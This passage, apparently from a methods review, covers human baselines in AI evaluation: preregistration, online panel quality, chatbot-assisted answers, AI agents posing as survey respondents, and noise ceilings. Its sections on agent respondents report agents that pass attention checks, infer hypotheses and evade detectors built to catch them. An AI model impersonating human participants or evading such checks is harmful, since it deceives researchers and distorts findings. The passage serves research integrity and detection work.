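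Panels also change over time, which could explain some failed replications. The replications took place several years after the originals, and some of the original researchers worried that the pandemic had altered how people respond. Less attentive participants should weaken most effects, but 14 of the effects kept about 70% of their size while the other 12 nearly vanished. Laboratory projects had similar replication rates, which also suggests that panels were not the main cause. Researchers could test whether panels matter by running the same experiment on several at once and including an effect known to be reliable. If that effect disappeared too, the participants would be the likely cause.

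The evidence from the Mechanical Turk experiments best fits a mix of false positives and real but exaggerated effects. Small numbers of raters and incomplete instructions may be enough to explain why the rankings changed in the evaluations of language systems.

Even a result that replicates may be wrong. If one condition is so tedious that many people drop out, those who remain will differ from the people in the other condition, and repeating the study will reproduce the bias. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) note in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, that software bugs can also persist when results reproduce.

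### Preregistration

Preregistration is the main remedy for flexible analysis. Before collecting data, researchers publish a time-stamped plan that states their hypothesis, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis. Holzmeister and colleagues preregistered a plan for the whole project and one for each of the 41 possible replications. When a reviewer suggested two further definitions of success, the team reported the results and labelled them as unplanned. Researchers who preregister can still run analyses they didn't plan, and readers can see which ones were added later.

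Researchers have many choices in how they set a human baseline. In the earlier example, random clicking pulled the average down from 80% to 74.5%. A model that scores 77% is above the average for the full sample but below the average for the honest participants, so researchers who choose the exclusion rule after seeing the scores can decide whether the model beats the humans. A useful plan would fix the exclusion rule and the items, and say whether the baseline is the average, the median or the best participant. It would also fix the model's prompt and number of attempts, because rerunning a model with a different prompt is far cheaper than recruiting new people.

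A public plan might have deterred two of the flaws that Belz and colleagues found, the improvised attention checks and the reliance on a preferred participant. It wouldn't have caught the broken shuffling, which a pilot could have exposed, or the wrong scores, which readers could have corrected with open data. A plan also wouldn't make a small study more likely to detect a real effect.

Direct evidence that preregistration makes findings more credible is still limited, though Holzmeister and colleagues cite some recent studies in its favour. AI evaluation is only starting to adopt preregistration. STREAM asks developers to state what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they preregistered those conditions. *Evaluation Cards* includes preregistration and pilots but leaves the records to separate systems, because published results rarely show such decisions.

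Asking authors to describe their own methods may not be enough. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in conference checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. Belz and colleagues found that authors often believed they had reported everything when their descriptions were still ambiguous. They suggest having someone outside the team fill in a standard datasheet about the experiment, to see where that person gets stuck.

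## Whether online panel data can be trusted

Preregistration and full reporting don't help much if the respondents weren't paying attention or weren't people. Careless or dishonest people, people who let a chatbot answer for them, and programs that complete entire studies each distort a human baseline differently, and a method that catches one can miss the others.

### Careless and dishonest people

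Data quality depends heavily on the type of panel. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and scored their behavior on seven quality measures. Some platforms were direct panels, such as Prolific, which keep their own members. Others were marketplaces, which pool respondents from many suppliers, or hybrids of the two. On nearly every measure, direct panels did better than hybrids, and hybrids did better than marketplaces. The gap between panel types was several times larger than any effect of AI agents or chatbot help.

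Gordon and colleagues found that direct panels charged more per response but were the cheapest per response of acceptable quality. For example, if a marketplace charges $1 per response and half the responses are usable, each usable response costs $2. If a direct panel charges $1.80 and 95% of its responses are usable, each usable response costs about $1.90.

Prolific funded this study, and the results favor panels like Prolific's. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the authors, including Gordon, work for the company and that a third used to advise it. The other authors said Prolific hadn't paid them. The team preregistered the study. Natalia Pinzón, a University of California, Davis researcher who has studied survey data integrity and wasn't involved in the study, called it rigorous.

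Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), who work at universities, ran one survey on seven platforms for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Prolific's respondents failed the fewest tests for AI responses and Mechanical Turk's failed the most. This is some independent support for ranking Prolific above Mechanical Turk, but not for Gordon and colleagues' estimate of how much the human respondents differ, because the tests look for AI rather than carelessness.

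In August 2026, Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* showed how bad a marketplace sample can be. In November 2024, Pew asked 11,114 US adults from a marketplace called Lucid about four things that almost nobody could have done, such as visiting the International Space Station or using a social media platform Pew had invented. Between 6% and 10% of respondents said yes to each question, and 18% said yes to at least one. If the false answers had been independent, about 29% would have said yes at least once. The overlap suggests that a smaller group was saying yes to almost anything.

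Respondents who say yes to everything distort estimates of rare answers the most. If 3% of honest people hold a belief and 10% of the sample say yes regardless, the survey will show about 13%. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. According to the article, the result is almost certainly wrong because polls of this kind attract many bogus respondents. A study that checks whether a model gives rare answers as often as people do could be wrong for the same reason.

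Researchers sometimes mistake careless or dishonest people for bots. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses they collected on Mechanical Turk came from humans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, objected that Webb and Tangney had used raw data without basic quality checks, included people who never finished the survey, and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. Sulik also thought the survey was long and dull and paid too little. Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data are junk, depending on the platform.

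Between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman and colleagues studied who the bad respondents were. They showed respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal. Of the respondents with a record of poor data, 96% gave the Indian name. They also interviewed people by video whose answers had looked automated. The team found social networks where people traded tips for getting into surveys, and posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale.

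Litman cofounded CloudResearch, which sells access to panels and screening tools, but the video interviews are strong evidence that these respondents were real people and that many were not the Americans they claimed to be. If such people take an English reading test, their scores will lower a baseline meant to describe US adults. Most of the studies predate capable AI agents, so they can't show who is behind suspicious responses now.

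### What strict exclusions cost

Researchers usually exclude anyone who fails an attention check, but attentive people fail them too. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, and more than 16% of them failed some of the tests. Failing such a test mostly reflects how hard it is, so when nearly a fifth of participants fail a check, as in *Would I regret being different?*, it is hard to know how many of them were careless.

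The number of attention checks and the pass mark matter more than strictness. For example, attentive people might fail any one check 5% of the time through a momentary lapse, while people who click at random would pass a four-option check 25% of the time.

| Rule | Attentive people excluded | Random clickers kept |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no failures allowed | 5% | 25% |
| Eight checks, no failures allowed | 34% | Almost none |
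| Eight checks, up to two failures allowed | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Kang and colleagues used the rule in the last row for their online participants. With these error rates, it excludes fewer careful people and admits fewer careless ones than a single check that everyone must pass. A chatbot would pass all eight checks, so the rule protects only against careless people.

Excluding attentive people for occasional lapses also biases the baseline upward if those who lapse more often tend to score lower. Suppose a population averages 80% on a test, and a strict rule removes the fifth of people who lapse most often, who average 70%. The rest average 82.5%. A model that scores 81% is above the population average but below the average of the people who remain.

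Pew's study shows that screening can have complicated effects. Its researchers compared three ways of removing bogus respondents from the same sample. The first used the questions about impossible experiences, the second used a CloudResearch service that checks respondents before the survey starts, and the third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter database.

| Screening | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, among those left | Harris's lead over Trump (points) |
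|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 0 |
| Impossible experiences | 18% | 1% | 3 |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 6 |
| Voter database | 64% | 12% | 7 |

Matching to the voter database removed mostly good respondents. About half the sample declined to give a name and address, and only 3% of them were yes-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also supplied details that matched a real voter.

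In the last column, the unscreened sample, which had the candidates tied, was closer to the 2024 election result than any of the screened samples. Trump won by about two points. Genuine respondents in this sample leaned towards Harris and bogus respondents leaned heavily towards Trump, so the two errors happened to cancel. Removing the bogus respondents left the lean towards Harris. Screening is still worthwhile because the errors will not usually cancel, but passing the quality checks does not make a sample representative.

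Screening also reduces precision. Removing half the sample makes the confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide, so researchers who expect to exclude many people need to recruit more at the start. The 48% failure rate comes from a marketplace sample and would probably be much lower on a direct panel.

### AI-assisted answers

The best evidence on chatbot use comes from workers' own chat histories. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected donated chat logs and records of past studies from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They looked for messages sent during a study and used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT's reply had supplied any part of an answer. The model's labels matched a person's in 88 of the 100 cases that both labeled.

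The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT helped with 1.00% of them (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), and the rate did not rise detectably over the period. Workers sent ChatGPT a message, even an unrelated one, during only 1.76% of submissions, so the true rate can't be much higher even if the language model made mistakes.

Yet 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so someone who used it once counts towards the 68% but adds almost nothing to the 1% of submissions that were assisted. 21 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%.

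Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same as for the others. They also approved all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly forbade AI. Some researchers may still have noticed the AI use, since some pay everyone and exclude bad data later. But Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions, and about half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers, such as a choice or a rating.

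The 1% estimate could be too low or too high. Three-quarters of the donors also used other chatbots, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't see those histories. If the other chatbots helped with as many additional submissions as ChatGPT did, the rate would be 2%. But the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably seek help more often than other workers. The donors also selected themselves. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. Those who dropped out at the last step used ChatGPT about as much as those who stayed, but they may have used it differently.

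Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Another group saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them, so they could include AI use without revealing it. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the AI statement gave an estimate of 14%, not clearly different from 11%. Both figures look low, because about 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, the total would be at least 43%. People may forget a single lookup or not think of it as help, so self-reports are a poor guide to how often workers use AI on studies.

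Studies that look for signs of AI use find more of it. For *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Asher, Gold and colleagues recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. They flagged people who pasted text or typed far fewer characters than their answers contained, then checked each case by hand. About 9% of participants gave answers consistent with AI help or other outsourcing. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

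Xu and Malkin's groups were small. The 8% on Prolific is 4 people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. A longer version of the survey on Prolific produced one suspected case, and a version that asked people not to use AI produced none. The 84% on Mechanical Turk is 41 people out of 49, and even a wide interval around it stays far above Prolific's rate. However, about two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

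The effect of AI help on a score depends on who uses it. Asher and colleagues' flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, if 9% of participants had an advantage that large, the average would rise by 2 points. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that checked their reading, compared with 91% of everyone else. Nearly all the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, and they may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

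When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste for Mechanical Turk participants, suspected AI use fell to around 28%, but 29% of the responses were now poor, such as "yes" in answer to an open-ended question. The restriction may only have led some people who had relied on a chatbot to answer carelessly instead.

### AI agent respondents

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, made the strongest case for alarm in a 2025 *PNAS* paper. He built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of attention checks. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, which is a broader claim because platforms also monitor accounts and devices. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, the agent also kept a consistent identity throughout a survey. It could infer a researcher's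 hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

That last ability, guessing the hypothesis, is the most worrying for research because it can create an effect, whereas random clicking usually weakens one. Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few were needed because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people.

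An AI agent that does well on quality checks looks like a conscientious person, so a low failure rate no longer shows that a sample is human. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, argues that psychologists can no longer treat careful, coherent answers as good data, as they have for two decades. Lin considers text-heavy tasks the most exposed, and studies with supervision or verified identities less so.

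Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suspected that bots had already reached experiments that measure response times. They had tested 39 Prolific participants on how quickly they responded to a cued location. Human response times usually include a tail of slow responses, vary more when they are slower on average, and depend slightly on the previous trial. Several participants' data lacked one or more of these features and looked more like simulated data.

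But some real people are also unusual, and a study that checks several features will find some of them. If 5% of people look odd on each of three independent features, about 14% will look odd on at least one, which is five or six people out of 39. Van der Stigchel and colleagues noted that the suspicious features did not all occur in the same participants and took this as a sign that bots vary in sophistication, but chance would also produce this pattern.

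In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalyzed data from Van der Stigchel's group and compared it with data from a similar task that people had done offline. Chetverikov concluded that unusual response times are not evidence of bots, and argued that building a bot for a single task wouldn't be profitable. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group accepted that its evidence was insufficient, and it no longer claims to have found bots among its participants. It kept its warning because it had since recorded videos of bots completing three standard types of experiment.

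Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, similarly distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when given the link, and agents that work inside a managed panel without human involvement. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey. To earn money on a panel such as Prolific, an agent would also need an account with a credible history, and would have to avoid looking like the other accounts its owner runs. Rothschild and colleagues say nobody has tested whether an agent can do this. They posted their reply after *PNAS* rejected it, and disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

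Two studies have looked for agents on real panels. Gordon and colleagues found signs of them in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were low in quality, while the chatbots the team tried on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. This suggests the flagged respondents were simple scripts, which existed long before chatbots.

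In a trial, Prolific's detection tool identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. The trial was too small to distinguish an error rate of 1% from zero, since the true rate of either error could still be as high as 2.4%. Only five agents completed the 125 AI surveys, 25 each, so the trial provides little information about other kinds of agents.

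Zhang and colleagues kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the people they tested in person had failed and that caught a large share of commercial AI agents. Together, these tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group is not statistically significant. With 200 respondents, Prolific's true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Some of those flagged online may also have been people who looked up or pasted answers, which the in-person participants could not do.

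Low failure rates could also mean that the tests missed the best agents. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that would avoid detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. One designer who did know built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment, so it would currently lose money. That cost is less of a deterrent to someone who wants to distort the results than to someone who wants the payment, and it will fall as AI gets cheaper.

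Both sides rely on evidence that others can't check. Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the Prolific-funded study because the company hasn't made its detection tool available to them. There are good reasons to keep the code and the tool private, since either could help people cheat. Zhang and colleagues' study is more persuasive on how common agents are, because it has public data, a human comparison group and no obvious commercial stake. Its evidence is good for Prolific and Mechanical Turk in 2026 but weaker for the other platforms, each of which had between 76 and 205 respondents.

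### Why the estimates differ

The published estimates range from 1% to 84%, but they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% | – |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever done this | 68% | – |
| Asher and colleagues | People whose keystrokes don't match their answers | 9% | – |
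| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI | 8% | 84% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged as automated | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |

The largest differences in data quality are between platforms. Every study that tested both Prolific and Mechanical Turk found far more suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk has accepted no new customers since the end of July 2026, so its rates of suspicious responses now matter mainly for judging older baselines and for researchers who already have accounts. These rates also don't apply to every earlier study, because some, such as the one by Holzmeister and colleagues, screened people on Mechanical Turk before admitting them.

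Much of the disagreement about AI use on Prolific comes from what each study counts. A study that counts people who have ever used AI will report a much higher figure than one that counts submissions made with AI. The kind of task matters too. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies, many of which probably gave people little reason to ask for help, and found AI assistance more often in studies that paid more or took longer. The detection studies asked for written answers, which are easy to delegate to AI. Veselovsky and colleagues, cited by Xu and Malkin, estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize text.

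Detection methods also make mistakes, which matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose 1% of people use a chatbot and a detector catches all of them but also flags 3% of everyone else. It will flag about 4% of the sample, and about three-quarters of those people won't have used a chatbot. Broader signs of AI use can flag even more people. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. They treat this as a sign of potential AI use, and many of the answers did look machine-written, but people also copy text to look up a word or save their work. For this reason, Xu and Malkin required a pattern of repeated copying and pasting.

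Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. This figure covers people who have ever done so, so it can't be compared with the share of AI-generated answers in a particular study.

Together, these studies suggest that participants use AI for a small percentage of Prolific submissions on average, and for more when a task involves writing. The rate is probably above average when participants take a difficult exam to provide a human baseline, because the exam is long, often pays a bonus for correct answers, and has questions that a chatbot can answer well. None of the studies measured AI use on such exams directly.

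### What bad data do to a comparison

Suppose people who try their best score 90% on a test with four options per question, and 10% of the sample guess at random. The guessers score 25% on average, so the baseline reads

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 25% = 83.5%.

If a share g of the sample guesses, the baseline falls by g times the gap between the true score and chance. Guessing therefore lowers the baseline most on tests that people find easy. With chance at 25%, guessing by 10% of the sample would reduce a true score of 40% by only 1.5 points.

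Researchers can recover the true score from the measured one if they know g, the share of participants who guess, but they seldom know it precisely. A measured score of 83.5% implies a true score of 86.6% if 5% of people guessed, and 93.8% if 15% did. A model that scores 97% is ahead of people in either case, but a model that scores 90% is ahead in the first and behind in the second. Reporting the range is more honest than picking one value of g, and it shows readers whether the conclusion depends on g.

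Using the median score instead of the average also reduces the effect of guessers. If attentive people's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, 10% of guessers lower the median by about 0.7 points and the average by 6.5. ARC Prize adopted the median for other reasons.

When participants use a chatbot to answer, the measured human baseline moves towards the chatbot's score. For example, if people score 45% on a hard exam, the model under test scores 85%, and the model supplies 10% of the "human" answers, the baseline rises to 49%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 36.

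The same happens when researchers compare how people and a model spread their answers, for example with total variation, the distance that Pandita and colleagues used. Let H be the share of people who would choose an option unaided and M the model's share. If a fraction c of the collected answers comes from the model, the measured human share is (1 − c)H + cM. Its difference from the model's share is

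(1 − c)H + cM − M = (1 − c)(H − M).

Every difference shrinks by the factor 1 − c, so total variation, which is half the sum of their absolute values, shrinks by the same factor. In the earlier example, 60% of people call a comment toxic and the model does so 90% of the time, so the true distance is 0.30. The measured distance is 0.297 if 1% of answers come from the model, 0.273 if 9% do, and 0.048 if 84% do, which would look like a close match to people.

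Here c is the share of answers that came from a chatbot, which is usually lower than the share of people who used one. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 40% of the assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT. At the average rate on Prolific, the effect on the measured distance would therefore be under 1%, much less than the error from having only five judges per item.

Participants who answer with a chatbot can change the ranking of two models that are about equally close to people. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic, while the first model does so 90% of the time and the second 31% of the time. The second model is slightly closer to people, at a distance of 0.29 rather than 0.30. If 10% of the answers come from the first model, the measured human share rises to 63%. The first model is then 0.27 away and the second 0.32, so the order reverses. These participants probably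 use whichever chatbot is most popular, so that chatbot gets an unfair advantage in comparisons of how human-like models are.

Undetected AI help also weakens experiments on people. Asher and colleagues estimate that the rate they found can shrink effects by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. Under the 16/d² rule for sample size, a 10% smaller effect needs 23% more people, so most of the increase comes from the smaller effect. AI help can also increase estimates. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation by Westwood and Frederick in which AI assistance at a rate of 4.4% raised an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

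Zhang and colleagues found a distortion in real data when they asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, against 0.86 for people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed an AI test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. However, only 59 Mechanical Turk respondents remained and about a quarter of the original gap was still there, so this doesn't show that the two groups were alike.

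### What would settle the dispute

Researchers now agree that AI agents can complete surveys, but disagree about how many do so on real panels and whether anyone would notice. Researchers could test this by placing a known number of agents on a panel, with the platform's consent, in studies set up for the purpose. The staff who look for fraud would not know which accounts were involved. If the platform caught all of 300 agents, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. If many went undetected for months, Westwood's warning would apply to managed panels as well as to single surveys.

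The most useful study of AI-assisted answers would combine two existing methods by running keystroke detectors on workers who have agreed to donate their chat histories, including those from services other than ChatGPT. The histories would show which flagged workers had used a chatbot and which chatbot users the detectors had missed. If the detectors flag 9% of workers but only 2% used a chatbot according to their histories, the higher estimates consist mostly of false alarms. If the histories also show chatbot use of about 9% on writing tasks, the average of 1% is misleading for those tasks.

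Platform comparisons also need to be larger. By the earlier formula for proportions, measuring a 6% failure rate to within 1 point takes about 2,200 people per platform, roughly ten times as many as Zhang and colleagues had on Prolific. They recommend repeating such audits independently, because the panels and the AI tools keep changing. The tests would also have to change, since designers who know the tests can prepare their agents for them.

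Until then, a researcher can check an important baseline for contamination by collecting part of it in person. If supervised participants and panel members from the same population score about the same on the same items, contamination is probably too small to matter. Lin recommends using different settings for different purposes, which would mean panels for exploratory work and supervised participants for the most important claims.

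Lin also questions whether participants should have to work without AI, which better detection can't settle. Many people now use chatbots for everyday tasks, so a baseline without them may describe conditions that are becoming less common. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* allowed its participants to use AI tools, which makes sense for measuring what people can do with the tools they have, but a study of how people think needs unaided answers. Researchers have to decide which they want before they collect the data, and tell participants what is allowed.

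## How well a perfect model could score

Even if every respondent were honest and worked without a chatbot, they would still disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so no model could match every answer. For example, if 70% of people find one sentence more natural than another, the best a model can do is pick the more popular sentence every time, which would match 70% of individual answers. This maximum is called the item's noise ceiling.

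A raw score is hard to interpret unless we know the highest score a perfect model could get. A correlation of 0.60 between a model's predictions and people's average ratings could mean that the model has a lot of room to improve, or that it does nearly as well as the ratings allow.

### Why the ceiling is a square root

Suppose 25 people rate how authentic each image in a large set looks, and researchers average the ratings for each image. Each average equals the image's true value (the average rating that an unlimited number of similar people would give) plus noise. If the true values have variance T across images and the noise has variance N, the reliability of the averages is R = T/(T + N).

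A perfect model predicts the true values exactly. The noise is unrelated to the true values, so the covariance between the model's predictions and the averages is just T, and their correlation is

T / √(T × (T + N)) = √(T/(T + N)) = √R.

If the reliability is 0.49, a perfect model would correlate with the averages at 0.70. The averages from a second group of 25 people would correlate with the first group's at only 0.49, because both sets of averages contain noise. A model can therefore agree with a group of people better than another group does and still be far from perfect.

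### Splitting the participants in half

Researchers rarely have a second group, so they usually split the one they have. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, split a group of 25 people who had rated AI-generated images. The procedure below uses an invented correlation as an example.

1. Divide the 25 people at random into groups of 12 and 13, and average each group's ratings of each image.
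2. Correlate the two groups' averages across the images.
3. Repeat this with 20 random splits, because any one split is arbitrary, and average the correlations. Suppose the result is 0.325.
4. Convert this figure, which describes half the people, into the reliability of all 25 with the Spearman-Brown formula: 2 × 0.325 / 1.325 = 0.49.
5. Take the square root, which gives a ceiling of 0.70.

A model that correlates at 0.60 with the average of all 25 people has reached 0.60/0.70, or 86%, of the ceiling. Skipping the fourth step would give a ceiling of 0.57 and an impossible score of 105%. Skipping the fifth would give a score of 122%.

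The best models in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study reached about 80% of the ceiling. Some models predicted the ratings well mainly by tracking image quality, which correlates with authenticity. A model that reaches a high share of the ceiling predicts people's ratings well, but it may use different cues from the ones people use.

### Scoring against one person at a time

Some studies compare a model with each participant separately and average the results. This lowers the ceiling, because one person's answers are noisier than an average across participants. Researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper bound for the ceiling.

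Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, asked 30 people which digits they saw in 820 images, most of which the researchers had built to make two image-recognition models disagree. To get a lower bound on a perfect model's score, they correlated each person's answers with the average of the other 29, then averaged the 30 correlations. The average of 29 people still contains some noise, so a perfect model should do slightly better. For the upper bound, they found the predictions that would agree best with these particular 30 people. Those predictions partly fit the noise in each person's answers, so a model that has never seen the data shouldn't be able to do as well. All nine models scored below the lower bound.

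If everyone's answers are equally noisy, the bounds depend on the number of people n and the correlation r between two people's answers. A perfect model scores √r against one person, which is 0.55 when r = 0.3. The average of the other people scores r / √(r + (1 − r)/(n − 1)), and the average of everyone, including that person, scores √(r + (1 − r)/n).

| People | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
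| 3 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

With three people, the bounds are so far apart that we can learn little about the model from them. With 12, a model that scores 0.52 is above the lower bound but still short of perfect.

For *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), Guo, Schütt and colleagues recruited 864 people on Prolific, with 12 people per set of images. Participants arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. They did every trial twice, and the researchers averaged the two attempts, which reduces the noise and raises the highest score a model could reach. None of their six models reached that ceiling, and the gap was wider for faces that the researchers had designed to make the models disagree.

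A ceiling also applies only to the items people judged. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) asked 100 people, in groups of ten, which of two sentences they were more likely to come across. The lower bound on the ceiling was how often the majority vote of the other nine people in a group predicted a person's choice. On randomly chosen sentences, nine language models did about equally well. On sentence pairs picked because two of the models disagreed about them, six of the nine fell significantly below the lower bound. When a program altered the sentences to create stronger disagreements, all but GPT-2 did. A model that looks close to the ceiling on ordinary items may therefore be far below it on items chosen or altered to make models disagree.

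### Two ceilings for smell

A ceiling can mislead if researchers calculate it for a different comparison from the one they make with the model. In *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?*, Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested how well models of chemical structure predict people's ratings of odors, such as how fruity or sweaty a substance smells. For a dataset in which 55 people rated 480 substances, they reported a ceiling of 0.28 and average model correlations between 0.17 and 0.22. For one in which three people rated 160 substances, the ceiling was 0.70 and the average correlations were between 0.25 and 0.35. They concluded that the models were fairly close to the limit in the larger dataset and had room to improve in the smaller.

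These ceilings come from correlating each rater with an average that included that rater, as in the upper bound above. With three raters, each person makes up a third of the average, so even random ratings would produce a ceiling of 1/√3, or 0.58. With 55 raters, random ratings would produce only 0.13. Much of the difference between 0.28 and 0.70 may therefore come from the number of raters.

But they scored the models against the average of all 55 raters, which is far less noisy than one person's rating. Under the formula for the upper bound, a ceiling of 0.28 implies a correlation of about 0.06 between two raters. The average of 55 such raters has a reliability of about 0.78, so the ceiling for predicting that average is 0.88. The same calculation for three raters gives 0.69.

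| | 55 raters | 3 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's correlation | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Published ceiling | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Best model's share of the published ceiling | 79% | 50% |
| Estimated ceiling for the average of all raters | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Best model's share of the estimated ceiling | 25% | 51% |

The estimates are rough because they assume equally noisy raters and start from figures averaged over many odor descriptions. They still reverse the conclusion, since the larger dataset leaves the models more room to improve.

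### Dividing by the ceiling

Many studies divide the observed correlation by the ceiling and report the result as a corrected score. The full correction also allows for noise in the model:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × model reliability).

If a model always gives the same answers, its reliability is 1 and the formula divides by the human ceiling. Otherwise, researchers have to measure the model's reliability. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten versions of each model from different random starting points and averaged the correlations between the versions' predictions. If that average were 0.90 in the earlier example, the highest possible correlation would be √(0.49 × 0.90), or 0.66, and the model's 0.60 would be 90% of it. The formula uses the human reliability, 0.49. Using the human ceiling, 0.70, by mistake would give a limit of 0.79, which is too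 high.

The weak point of the correction is that the reliability is also an estimate. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.49 over 140 items is about 0.36 to 0.62. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.79, and the model's 0.60 could be anywhere from 100% to 76% of it. From the same raw result, one paper could report that the model matches people perfectly and another that it falls about a quarter short of the ceiling.

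Small human samples make this instability worse. They lower the reliability and therefore the ceiling, and an error of a given size in the reliability changes a low ceiling more than a high one. With about nine times as many judgments per item, the reliability in the example would rise to 0.90, and the ceiling estimated from the same 140 items would lie between 0.93 and 0.96. The model's raw correlation would rise to about 0.81, and its corrected score would lie between 84% and 88%. Corrected scores can also exceed 100%. If the reliability were estimated at 0.30, the model with the raw correlation of 0.60 would score 110%.

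Researchers can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples both people and items and recalculates the model's score and the ceiling together each time. Dividing by a single fixed ceiling leaves out the error in estimating the ceiling.

The correction also works for only some kinds of bad data. Random clicking adds noise, which lowers both the raw score and the reliability, so the correction largely cancels it out. Answers that participants copy from a chatbot tend to agree with one another, which raises the reliability, and the correction counts that agreement as agreement among people.

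### When researchers can't compute a ceiling

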